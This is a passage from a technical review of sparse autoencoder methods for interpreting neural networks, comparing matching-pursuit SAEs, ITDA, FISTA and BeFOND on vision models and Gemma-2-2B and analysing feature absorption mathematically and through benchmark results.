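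The formula assumes atoms of length one, but not all software enforces this. If an atom has length 0.9 and the algorithm doesn't correct for it, a step removes only 81% of what lies along that atom. In the Gemma test described below, the atoms of the sparser MP-SAEs shrank below length one. This may be harmless, because when two active atoms overlap positively, the first coefficient is too large, and a shorter atom partly corrects for this by subtracting less. But shrinking the atoms could also reduce the error without improving their directions.

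### Reconstruction on vision models

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports tests on the final layers of four image models, DINOv2, a standard vision transformer (ViT), CLIP and SigLIP. The last two map images and captions into a shared space. The researchers trained each SAE for 50 passes over the 1.3 million images in ImageNet. DINOv2 produces about 261 activations per image, so each of its SAEs trained on roughly 17 billion activations, counting repeats. Every dictionary had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions. At similar L0, the MP-SAEs explained more variance than the standard SAEs on all four models.

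This comparison is reasonably fair. All methods had the same data, dictionary size and learning-rate schedule, and the MP-SAE had about half as many parameters because it has no encoder matrix. The researchers trained just one SAE per setting, but the ranking was the same across four models and a range of sparsity levels, so it is probably not due to chance. They did not equalise computation, which is much higher for an MP-SAE.

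A better reconstruction can come from a worse code, so the researchers also measured how much the atoms overlap. They used the Babel function, which gives the largest total overlap between any one atom and r others. MP-SAE dictionaries had more overlap than standard ones, but the atoms active together on an input had less. The lower overlap among active atoms follows largely from the algorithm, since subtracting an atom also lowers the scores of similar ones, as Google DeepMind's team had seen with gradient pursuit. The higher overlap across the dictionary is more informative, because it shows that training with a search allows similar atoms to coexist, which a one-pass encoder discourages.

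Another measure, the effective rank, estimates how varied the combinations of active latents are. On images, it kept rising as MP-SAEs used more latents, but soon levelled off for standard SAEs. The paper interprets this as MP-SAEs discovering additional structure in the representations, but a search that fits noise would also use an ever wider range of latents. On a small language model trained on children's stories, the effective rank of the MP-SAE's codes rose, peaked and then fell, which the paper attributes to redundancy.

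### Features shared by images and text

CLIP's training brings an image and its caption close together in the shared space, yet standard SAEs often learn separate latents for the two. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measures this with a modality score for each latent,

average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on text).

A score of 1 means the latent responds only to images, 0 means it responds only to text, and 0.5 means it responds equally to both. The researchers trained SAEs with five active latents on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions from COCO. With standard SAEs, most scores were close to 0 or 1. MP-SAEs had many more latents with intermediate scores. The same pattern appeared with SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2.

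The proposed explanation is that matching pursuit first accounts for whatever distinguishes images from text and then finds the content they share. This is plausible. Suppose all image activations contain a common vector u and all captions a different common vector v. The score of a "zebra" atom d is then its true strength plus d·u for an image or d·v for a caption. A one-pass latent has only one bias, which can't correct for both offsets. Matching pursuit can subtract u or v first and then score the zebra atom on the remainder.

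The modality score doesn't show that a latent has the same meaning for images and captions. It compares only average strengths, so a latent that fired on pictures of zebras and on captions about kitchens could also score 0.5. With five latents per input, some atoms may well serve two unrelated purposes. A stronger test would check whether a latent that fires on an image also fires on that image's caption.

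### Changing the number of steps

Users of an MP-SAE can change the number of steps after training. The first 20 steps of a 50-step search are the same as a 20-step search, and further steps never increase the error. They can therefore set a target error and let the search use as many atoms as each input requires.

TopK SAEs are less flexible. On DINOv2, their error could rise when they used more latents than in training. The extra latents add to parts of the input that other latents have already reconstructed, so the sum overshoots. The error of ReLU SAEs levelled off because they had no more active latents to add.

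The researchers found the same pattern on the story model, a transformer with four layers and about a million parameters. Both SAEs were trained with 100 active latents. When more were used, the TopK SAE's error rose sharply while the MP-SAE's continued to fall. The MP-SAE developed this ability to use extra latents only during training, since the error of its early checkpoints levelled off. Gao and colleagues obtained similar flexibility for TopK SAEs by training with several values of k, so the ability is not unique to greedy methods.

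None of this tells a user when to stop, since later steps may add atoms whose features are absent.

### MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2B

In the most informative test of MP-SAEs on a language model, from December 2025, a SynthSAEBench co-author trained them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens of text. Two of the MP-SAEs stopped when the residual became small enough or they reached a limit of 300 or 400 steps, which gave average L0s of about 85 and 265. A third always ran 85 steps. For comparison, he trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0, width, data and hardware.

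The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction at both sparsity levels, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the worst. On sparse probing the MP-SAEs came last. He used more than 140 classification datasets and allowed the classifier either one latent or 16, and in both cases every MP-SAE scored clearly below the one-pass SAEs. (The MP-SAEs also did badly on a test for feature absorption, which the next section covers.)

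Single-latent probing might slightly underrate search-based encoders. If two overlapping features tend to occur together, a one-pass encoder's latent for the first can fire falsely on the second and still help predict the first. A search would remove this help by explaining away the overlap. But the effect should matter less when probing with 16 latents, and the MP-SAEs still scored lower there.

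He said the test was not rigorous. He ran each setting only once, used fewer tokens than many SAEs receive, and made little attempt to tune the MP-SAEs. But he had just added the method to SAELens, a widely used library for SAEs, and had hoped it would work. All three MP-SAEs gave the same result, which agrees with SynthSAEBench. He concluded that MP-SAEs are interesting for research on new designs but should not be the first choice for interpreting a language model. Vafaii and colleagues cite this recommendation in their review of iterative methods.

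None of his MP-SAEs had dead latents, although he used no special measures to prevent them. This is only weak evidence that the latents are useful, because the residual can point in almost any direction late in a search, so nearly every atom will sometimes be the best match.

### The cost of a greedy step

A greedy step takes about as much computation as a full SAE encoding. In Gemma-2-2B, where an activation has 2,304 numbers, one step with 32,768 atoms takes about 75 million multiplications, so a search of 85 steps takes about 6.4 billion per token. The steps also have to run one after another, so they make poor use of graphics processors, which are fast only when doing many operations at once.

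On one Nvidia H100 processor, the MP-SAEs with a variable number of steps took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two hours for the other SAEs. Without a limit on the number of steps, training could take more than 100 hours. The MP-SAE with exactly 85 steps trained more than three times faster than the variable ones and reconstructed slightly better than the variable one with the same L0, so varying the number of steps had no visible benefit. The 85-step MP-SAE took far less than 85 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE, probably because running Gemma itself takes up much of the ordinary SAE's two hours.

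Slow encoding also affects evaluation. Two of the standard SAEBench tests rely on a fast encoder and took too long to be practical with an MP-SAE.

There is a way to make the search cheaper once the dictionary is finished. If the search selects atom dⱼ with coefficient z, the new scores are

Dᵀ(r − zdⱼ) = Dᵀr − zDᵀdⱼ.

The first term on the right is the vector of old scores, and the second needs only the dot products of dⱼ with the other atoms. Storing these dot products in a table reduces each step from 2,304 multiplications per atom to one. The table for 32,768 atoms has about 1.1 billion entries and takes up about 4 gigabytes, while one for 524,288 atoms would take up more than a terabyte. Every dictionary update during training would also make the table out of date. So this method could greatly reduce the computation needed to run a medium-sized MP-SAE on a large body of text, but it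 helps less with training one.

### A dictionary of stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, avoid most of the training cost by not using gradient descent at all. Their dictionary consists of activations that the model actually produced. The algorithm builds it as follows:

1. Start with a small set of common activations as atoms.
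2. Take a new activation x and rebuild it by matching pursuit with a fixed number of atoms.
3. If the squared error is above a threshold τ, scale x to length one and add it to the dictionary.
4. Repeat for the remaining activations and remove duplicates.

A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error. Each atom is also labeled with the text and token that produced it.

ITDA reached its best performance after about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison were trained on hundreds of millions. Leask and colleagues put ITDA's training time at 1% of an SAE's. The difference is smaller in their figures for GPT-2 small, where an ITDA dictionary took eight minutes to train and an SAE took two to eight hours, or 15 to 60 times as long.

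The method needs so little compute that the team could build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card. Publicly available SAEs at the time covered models of up to 27 billion parameters. The card only had to process a million activations that the team had already collected. Running Llama to collect activations takes far more hardware, so the team did not evaluate the two dictionaries on SAEBench.

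The evidence of quality for Llama is therefore limited, consisting mainly of three latents that Leask and colleagues say they cherry-picked from the 70-billion-parameter model. One responds to the word "How", one to expressions of surprise and one to offers of help with homework. The "How" latent also had a coefficient of −3.6 on a sentence about a detox diet. ITDA allows negative coefficients, which are hard to interpret, though large ones are very rare.

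The main weakness of ITDA is that its atoms are themselves activations. Under the superposition hypothesis, each activation is already a sum of several features, so ITDA describes one mixture in terms of other mixtures. In one example from Llama, the token was "information", in a patent for a camera system. The strongest atom came from a text about electronic imaging, which fits the context. The fifth strongest came from a text about pregnancy, probably because its author was also gathering information. Each atom includes everything else that was present in its source text, and later atoms have to cancel what doesn't belong. Labels can therefore mislead, because nobody can tell from the label alone whether the atom represents the word or its context.

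ITDA recovered more of the loss than ReLU SAEs on two small Pythia models but less than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma-2-2B it recovered much less than the SAEs. Leask and colleagues also concede that recent SAEs do better on interpretability tests, though they warn that these tests are poorly suited to ITDA. They don't recommend ITDA where good SAEs already exist. These results are only weak evidence about greedy search itself, because ITDA's dictionary is so different from a trained one.

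### Comparing two models with ITDA

ITDA has an unusual advantage for comparing models. The atoms of two SAEs trained on different models are directions in unrelated spaces, so comparing them requires a learned translation. Each ITDA atom corresponds to a particular token in a text, so researchers can compare two models' dictionaries directly by running both models on the same text. Leask and colleagues measure similarity as the number of tokens selected for both dictionaries divided by the number selected for at least one.

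This works because matching pursuit depends only on dot products. If one model's activations were an exact rotation of the other's, all dot products between activations would be the same. The search would then make the same choices with the same errors, and the algorithm would store the same tokens.

The team tested the measure on five copies of GPT-2 small that differed in their random starting weights, and five of GPT-2 medium. The task was to match each layer of one copy to the corresponding layer of another. ITDA was correct in 88% of cases for the small model and 89% for the medium one. An earlier method that also compares activations with a set of reference inputs reached 87% and 78%, and CKA, a standard similarity measure, reached 69% and 61%.

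This is good evidence that the stored tokens reflect a layer's geometry, but the result doesn't depend on the atoms being interpretable. Leask and colleagues suggest using ITDA to find worrying changes after fine-tuning, such as increased scheming or sycophancy, but they did not test this.

### Sparse coding on GPT-2

The non-greedy methods also have mixed results on language models. O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE, classical sparse coding and a deeper one-pass encoder on GPT-2. They scored interpretability automatically, by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict from the description which other texts activate it. The median F1 of these predictions was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the deeper encoder.

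Sparse coding beat the SAE on the artificial data but not here, which suggests that its advantage doesn't automatically carry over. The deeper encoder's better score is harder to interpret. An encoder with its own hidden layer might compute a concept that is only scattered across the activation, and a latent can be easy to describe even if GPT-2 never uses it. Automated scores are doubtful evidence in any case. Leask and colleagues question their usefulness, citing research on SAEs trained on transformers with random weights.

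### Dictionary learning with FISTA

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested classical dictionary learning with FISTA on eight text-classification datasets. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms and three random seeds, a classifier averaged 95.79% accuracy with the FISTA codes, 95.62% with the raw activations, and 94.63% with the codes of a TopK SAE. FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six.

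The advantage over the TopK SAE is much larger than the variation between seeds. The advantage over the raw activations is only 0.17 points, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.04. Three seeds are too few to be confident about such a small difference. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the FISTA codes scored 92.38%, while the SAE codes and the raw activations both scored 92.21%. This difference is about equal to the standard deviation between seeds for the raw activations.

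The probing classifier had access to the complete code, not just one or a few latents. Its scores therefore measure how much information about the concept survives in the code, not whether any single latent corresponds to it. A code with more active latents would normally preserve more information, so the comparison with TopK is only fair if both methods use about the same number.

The experiment shows that per-input inference is feasible with 16,384 atoms on a real language model. It doesn't test the main claim from the artificial data, that searches handle new combinations of features better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text.

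### BeFOND on Gemma

The strongest results for per-input inference come from BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues also trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used 50 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms, and compared it with several SAEs and another iterative method. They also evaluated Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on 4 billion tokens at the smallest of these widths and 8 billion at the largest.

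Their two main tests were sparse probing with a single latent and RAVEL. RAVEL measures whether intervening on a few latents can change one attribute of something the model represents, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. The final score is the average of success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others.

| Method | Single-latent accuracy, 16k atoms | Single-latent accuracy, 524k atoms | RAVEL, 16k atoms | RAVEL, 524k atoms |
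|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Other iterative method | 0.761 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope, densest SAE | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.827 |

BeFOND has a large lead on RAVEL at every width and does better on both parts of the test. Results varied little between seeds (three for BeFOND and five for each method trained alongside it). BeFOND's lead on probing is much smaller. The densest Gemma Scope SAE was slightly more accurate at 16,384 and 65,536 atoms, and BeFOND moved ahead only with larger dictionaries. The difference almost disappeared when the classifier could use five latents.

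Probing accuracy peaked within the first few search steps, while RAVEL scores generally improved with a longer search. Detecting a concept may need only a little correction for overlap, whereas a clean intervention requires a code that leaves out latents belonging to other attributes.

Some choices in this comparison favour the SAEs. Vafaii and colleagues picked the L0 with the best score for each SAE, and could pick a different one for probing than for RAVEL. The chosen L0s were high, between 200 and 800 active latents. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, denser codes scored much better on both tests, so comparing BeFOND with a sparse SAE would be misleading.

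Other choices may favour BeFOND. Its settings changed with dictionary size, while the SAEs kept a single constant learning rate. On artificial data, better training recipes raised the MCC of a BatchTopK SAE from 0.53 to 0.81, so results from a standard recipe can greatly understate what an SAE can do. The researchers also whitened the activations for all the methods they trained themselves. Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. This treats those methods equally, but it changes the angles between features and may suit some methods better than others. Gemma Scope used different preprocessing, so comparisons with it are less controlled.

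### Fewer tokens but more computation

At the largest width, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-latent accuracy after about 6 million tokens. Vafaii and colleagues describe this as a more than thousandfold reduction in training data. But the BatchTopK SAE came within 0.001 of Gemma Scope's accuracy with 50 million tokens, so most of Gemma Scope's 8 billion tokens seem to have been unnecessary for any method, at least on this test. The researchers also used 500 million tokens to calculate the whitening and did not count these in the comparison.

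BeFOND needs far more computation per token. On eight Nvidia H200 processors, BeFOND with 524,288 atoms took 989 seconds to train on a million tokens, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At that rate, the full 50 million tokens would take BeFOND nearly 14 hours and BatchTopK about one. BatchTopK could process roughly 700 million tokens in those 14 hours, so BeFOND's lead might be smaller if both methods used equal computation. BatchTopK would probably still score lower on RAVEL, because Gemma Scope, trained on 8 billion tokens, scored well below BeFOND there.

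Iterative inference alone may not explain BeFOND's results. Like BeFOND, the other iterative method in the table infers probabilities, in its case over 20 steps, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. With 524,288 atoms, it did worse than BatchTopK on both tests, and its probing accuracy fell as the dictionary grew. This could mean that BeFOND's learning rule matters more than its inference, or that the baseline was weak. Training the baseline required limits on the gradients and a rule for skipping batches with unusually high loss, which suggests that it was unstable.

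None of these studies trained MP-SAEs, FISTA dictionaries and BeFOND on the same activations from a language model. The three non-greedy studies are also not fully independent, since David Klindt is an author of all of them. The closest substitute is to compare each method with BatchTopK on single-latent probing at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where MP-SAEs and the weaker iterative method scored below BatchTopK and BeFOND scored slightly above it. All three run a new search for every input, so searching per input can't explain why their results differ. For someone who wants latents that match known concepts and has limited computing time, a BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE is still the sensible first choice. BeFOND's extra computing time is easier to justify for interventions, where its advantage is large.

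## Tests for feature absorption

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent stops firing on some inputs where it applies because a more specific latent already includes its direction. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" if the dictionary also has a latent for that word. This can happen without any loss of reconstruction accuracy. The evidence on whether greedy search prevents absorption or makes it worse is contradictory.

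### A latent that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found feature absorption with a spelling task. Spelling makes a latent's misses easy to find because the first letter of every token is known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts containing lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ending with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope SAEs. None of the SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did.

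One SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 was 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". The probe classified that token correctly, and Gemma could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The second latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

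To test whether Gemma used that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. The effect was above 6, and every other latent's effect was below 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the latent's atom before zeroing the latent, the effect disappeared. Gemma therefore got the information that "short" starts with S from the "short" latent.

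Bussmann and colleagues found a similar gap in SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who labelled the general latent by looking at its strongest examples would have no reason to suspect that it didn't fire on "Lily".

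### Two ways to score it

A test for absorption must first distinguish it from feature splitting. In one layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". This splitting does little harm because the two latents together still cover the concept and are easy to find, whereas absorption leaves exceptions that follow no obvious rule.

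Their absorption rate takes account of this as follows:

1. Find the latent that best predicts the letter. Add further latents as long as each raises the F1 of the prediction by more than 0.03. These are the main latents.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much every active latent affects the model's spelling.
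4. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is larger than the runner-up's by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. It is conservative because it misses cases where two latents absorb the feature together or where the main latent still fires weakly. It is also unusable after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones.

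Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the third step with geometry so that the test would work at every layer. They measure how much each latent adds to the reconstruction along the probe's direction. If the main latents add up to less than the activation itself contains, the score for that token is

A / (A + M),

where M is the contribution of the main latents and A is that of the absorbing latents. The final score averages this over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, counting zero where there is no absorption. It picks up partial absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing latents.

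The score depends on which latents count as absorbing. The default settings that Karvonen and colleagues list include any other latent with a positive contribution, however small. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the same benchmark, which allows at most three absorbing latents and requires each to have a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe. The difference is large because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An SAE with many active latents would therefore always have some that point slightly towards the probe by chance, but a cosine of 0.1 would almost never arise that way, even among 32,000 random atoms.

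### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let p be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a child feature that never occurs without it, such as "short". Suppose the two directions have length one and are at right angles, and both features always occur at strength 1. The network then produces only the activations p and p + c.

The dictionary of true features, {p, c}, needs two atoms to rebuild p + c. The dictionary {p, a}, with a = (p + c)/√2, needs only a, at a strength of √2. Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, but the second lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41 whenever the child is present. Any training that rewards sparse codes therefore favors {p, a}.

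Chanin and colleagues prove that every small step toward absorption also lowers the L1 penalty. In their construction, the parent's latent has encoder weights p − δc and the child's atom is c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the L1 norm of the coefficients for the input p + c is 2 − δ. Part of this decrease comes from the child's atom growing longer, which allows a smaller coefficient. If the atoms must have length one, the norm is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

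They also observed absorption in a small experiment with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. A BatchTopK SAE also learned an absorbed solution in a slightly larger version of the experiment, so absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty.

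When the parent's strength varied, absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at only 0.22, and the latent did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A single combined atom can only represent the two features in a fixed ratio, so the SAE used the parent's latent for small corrections.

### What greedy search does with the same pair

A one-pass encoder has to learn weights that keep the parent's latent at zero when a child is present. The weights p − c do this, since they give a score of 1 on p and 0 on p + c. (A tied encoder couldn't do it, because p has the same dot product with both activations.) Keeping the latent at zero gets harder with more children. For 100 children at right angles to one another, the latent would need the weights p − c₁ − … − c₁₀₀. This vector is about ten times as long as p, so interference from unrelated features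 would also be about ten times as large.

Matching pursuit can keep a parent feature p from firing even though it has no learned encoder. With the dictionary {p, a}, the activation p + c scores 1 with p and 1.41 with a, so the search selects a. The residual is then zero, and p does not fire. The number of absorbed children p has makes no difference. With the dictionary {p, c}, which stores the child feature c separately, the search finds both features in two steps.

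The problem is therefore in the dictionary. But greedy inference makes such a dictionary easy to use, and the remaining question is whether training an MP-SAE would produce one.

That depends on how many steps the search may take. With one step, only {p, a} can rebuild p + c. With two steps, both dictionaries are perfect, and the result depends on where training starts. Suppose the atom for p is already correct and the other atom points along c + δp. After two steps, the squared error on p + c is

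[δ(1 − δ)/(1 + δ²)]².

This is zero at δ = 0 and at δ = 1, with a small maximum between them at δ = 0.41, where the atom bisects the angle between c and a. Gradient descent would move the atom towards whichever of c and a it starts nearer to. So in this simple case, training the MP-SAE does not favour the honest dictionary, but it does not work against it either as long as there are enough steps.

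### The argument from conditional orthogonality

*From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that matching pursuit suits hierarchies. It starts from earlier findings that language models tend to put parent and child concepts at right angles to each other, while concepts on the same level may overlap. The paper calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever features i and j are on different levels of the hierarchy.

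The pair {p, c} meets this condition, but {p, a} violates it because p·a is 0.71. The argument is that the next atom explains something new because the residual is always orthogonal to the latest atom, so the search should move from one level to the next. Costa and colleagues describe this as working from coarse structure to fine detail.

The algorithm makes the residual orthogonal, but this doesn't make the dictionary conditionally orthogonal. When the search rebuilds p + c with a alone, the residual is orthogonal to a, as the theorem requires, yet absorption is complete. The search also doesn't necessarily select the parent first. If the dictionary has separate atoms for p and c, the search selects whichever feature is stronger, and in Gemma the "short" latent was much stronger than the one for S.

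The experiments provide better support than the theory. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used an artificial tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, adapted from one by Bussmann and colleagues. Eleven features were at the top level, and three of these had three children each. Every input contained exactly one top-level feature. If that feature had children, at most one of them occurred at a time, each with a probability of 20%. Feature strengths had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The researchers also varied how much features on the same level overlapped, and ran each setting ten times.

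With no overlap between siblings, the MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes exactly. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned child atoms that pointed partly towards their parents. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this in some runs, but in those runs its sibling atoms pointed partly away from one another. Other runs failed. At an overlap of 0.3, the MP-SAE still recovered both the hierarchy and the overlaps. At 0.6 it compromised between the two, and at 0.9 it kept the levels separate but got the overlaps wrong.

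The MP-SAE succeeded here, though the absorption it avoided was mild. With no overlap between siblings, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs still activated the right latents, unlike in the "short" example, and only underestimated the parent's strength when a child was present. The test also involved no superposition, since it had 20 features in 20 dimensions.

Costa and colleagues also trained an MP-SAE with 1,000 atoms and ten steps directly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. The atoms with the highest average strength looked like whole digits, and the search tended to choose them early. Later steps added pen strokes. In TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, both the strongest and the most frequent atoms mostly looked like strokes.

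Costa and colleagues call these results hints of hierarchy, but it isn't clear that the whole digits are the parents. A stroke can occur in many digits, so it is the more general feature, and an atom for a complete 3 already contains the strokes of a 3. The strongest atoms also tended to fire slightly less often than the others, as expected of specific features. If the strokes are the parents, the search starts with a specific combination and corrects it afterwards, which resembles absorption. They did not measure absorption, and the images fit either interpretation.

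### The opposite result on Gemma

The December 2025 test on Gemma-2-2B, described in the previous section, included SAEBench's absorption score. The MP-SAEs scored much worse than the BatchTopK SAEs, although the case for MP-SAEs implied that they should solve absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs scored best.

He suggested that the better reconstruction and the worse absorption have the same cause. Absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with a given number of latents, so an encoder that is better at absorption should reconstruct better. The calculation above supports his suggestion, because a search can keep a parent latent off for any number of children, which a single row of encoder weights cannot do.

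The lack of tuning makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it probably doesn't explain the result. The MP-SAEs reconstructed well, so their training had not failed at its objective. Settings that improved reconstruction further might well have increased absorption.

### Why the two results may differ

The number of steps is one likely reason. On the artificial tree, the MP-SAE had no sparsity target and kept adding atoms until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active atoms stopped changing. The SAEs it was compared with had to average 1.36 active latents per input, the true number. Using one atom instead of two therefore gave the MP-SAE no advantage.

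The varying strengths also worked against absorption. If the strengths of parent and child vary independently, as in that experiment, the average squared errors on an input with both features come out roughly as follows:

| Dictionary | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, {p, c} | 1.9 | 0 |
| Absorbed, {p, a} | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With unlimited steps, the dictionary without absorption has lower error, because the absorbed one can't represent a changing ratio between parent and child features. When steps are scarce, absorption adds an error of about 0.06 but frees a step for something else. It lowers the total error whenever that step would reduce the error by more than 0.06.

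Both conditions were probably less favourable on Gemma. The MP-SAE with exactly 85 steps always had some residual left, so a spare step was always useful. The other two could take more steps when an input required them, so a shortage of steps can't be the whole explanation, but they also stopped well short of a perfect reconstruction. The token "short" always starts with S, so the two parts of its activation may occur in a nearly constant ratio, at least in early layers. One atom could then represent both parts with almost no loss of accuracy.

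SynthSAEBench gives some further evidence, because a child feature's strength there rises and falls with its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MP-SAEs did poorly on this benchmark. But MP-SAEs also overfitted superposition noise, and neither MCC nor F1 separates the effects of this overfitting from those of absorption.

The shape of the hierarchy may also matter. In the artificial tree, each parent had at most three children, and a child was present in 60% of the inputs that contained a parent with children. A first-letter feature has thousands of children, nearly all of them rare. Suppressing the parent is hardest for a one-pass encoder when there are many rare children, and a search then has its greatest advantage.

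### Could the metric be at fault?

SAEBench's absorption score was designed for one-pass SAEs and may be somewhat unfair to matching pursuit. Suppose the true child direction d overlaps with the parent direction p by 0.3, which violates conditional orthogonality, and the activation is p + 2d. The correct code is 1 for the parent and 2 for the child. If the probe finds p exactly, the child contributes 0.6 along the probe's direction and the parent's latent contributes 1, so the score is 0.38 even though the parent's latent has its correct value. Matching pursuit selects the child first, with a coefficient of 2.3, and then the parent, with a coefficient of 0.91, which raises the score to 0.43.

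The greedy order therefore adds a little to the score, but not enough to turn a good result into a bad one. The larger problem in this example is that the score treats any overlap between a specific feature and a general one as absorption, which affects every kind of SAE. The related measure of *full* absorption avoids this problem. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, it requires all the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe.

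The reliability of the absorption score is also unknown. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of SAEBench's measures for random noise and, where possible, for agreement with known features on artificial data. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality. Karvonen and colleagues had named absorption as one of two measures that separated SAE designs especially clearly. The other, spurious correlation removal, tests whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. Chanin found that scores on this second measure could get worse as an SAE trained and, at some settings, were negatively correlated with true quality, so a clear difference between designs is not enough to validate a measure.

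Comparing the dictionaries directly, without any codes, could settle much of this. If an MP-SAE has absorbed "starts with S", many of its atoms for particular S words should point partly in the direction of the S probe, and more so than the corresponding atoms of a BatchTopK SAE. This test would not depend on the order of a search or on how an encoder sets its thresholds. It would also be useful to repeat the artificial tree experiment with a tight limit on the number of steps and a fixed ratio between parent and child. If the explanation above is right, the MP-SAE should then start to absorb.

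Until someone runs these tests, the Gemma result is better evidence about language models, because it comes from one and uses realistic numbers of features and latents. However, it is a single test on one layer and only concerns first letters. The experiment on the artificial tree shows that an MP-SAE can learn a hierarchy correctly, but under conditions that removed most of the incentive for absorption.

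Holes in a latent's activity can also have causes other than a hierarchy. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) studied image-model latents that fire on only part of an object, leaving holes inside it. They attribute these holes to encoding each image patch separately, which MP-SAEs also do. Encouraging neighbouring patches to use similar codes improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings. This method still uses a learned encoder, so the experiments don't show whether greedy or one-pass inference is better, but they suggest that changing the search alone would not remove this cause of holes.

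### How Matryoshka training removes the incentive

A Matryoshka SAE penalizes the parent latent's failure to fire. Suppose p belongs to the first group of latents, which has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the child's latent belongs to a later group. On the activation p + c, the first group leaves a squared error of 1 if p fires and 2 if it doesn't. The complete dictionary can reach zero error either way. Bussmann and colleagues add up the errors of all the groups, so the total is 1 for the dictionary without absorption and 2 for the one with it. Once p fires at full strength, only c is left to reconstruct, and including p in the later latent's atom doesn't reduce the error.

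The protection works only when parent and child are in different groups, because the usual incentive to absorb remains within a group. Bussmann and colleagues reduce this problem in some of their SAEs by choosing the group boundaries at random for each batch.

Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, especially with 40 to 200 active latents. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs. Allowing more active latents also reduced absorption, as expected if sparsity causes it. MP-SAEs were not among the seven designs.

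*Feature Hedging* (2025) helps explain a drawback of Matryoshka training. Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents for a set of correlated features and mixes some of the missing ones into the atoms it has. It comes from the pressure to reconstruct, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to be sparse. Hedging puts part of the child feature into the parent's atom, while absorption puts the parent feature into the child's atom. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but allows more absorption.

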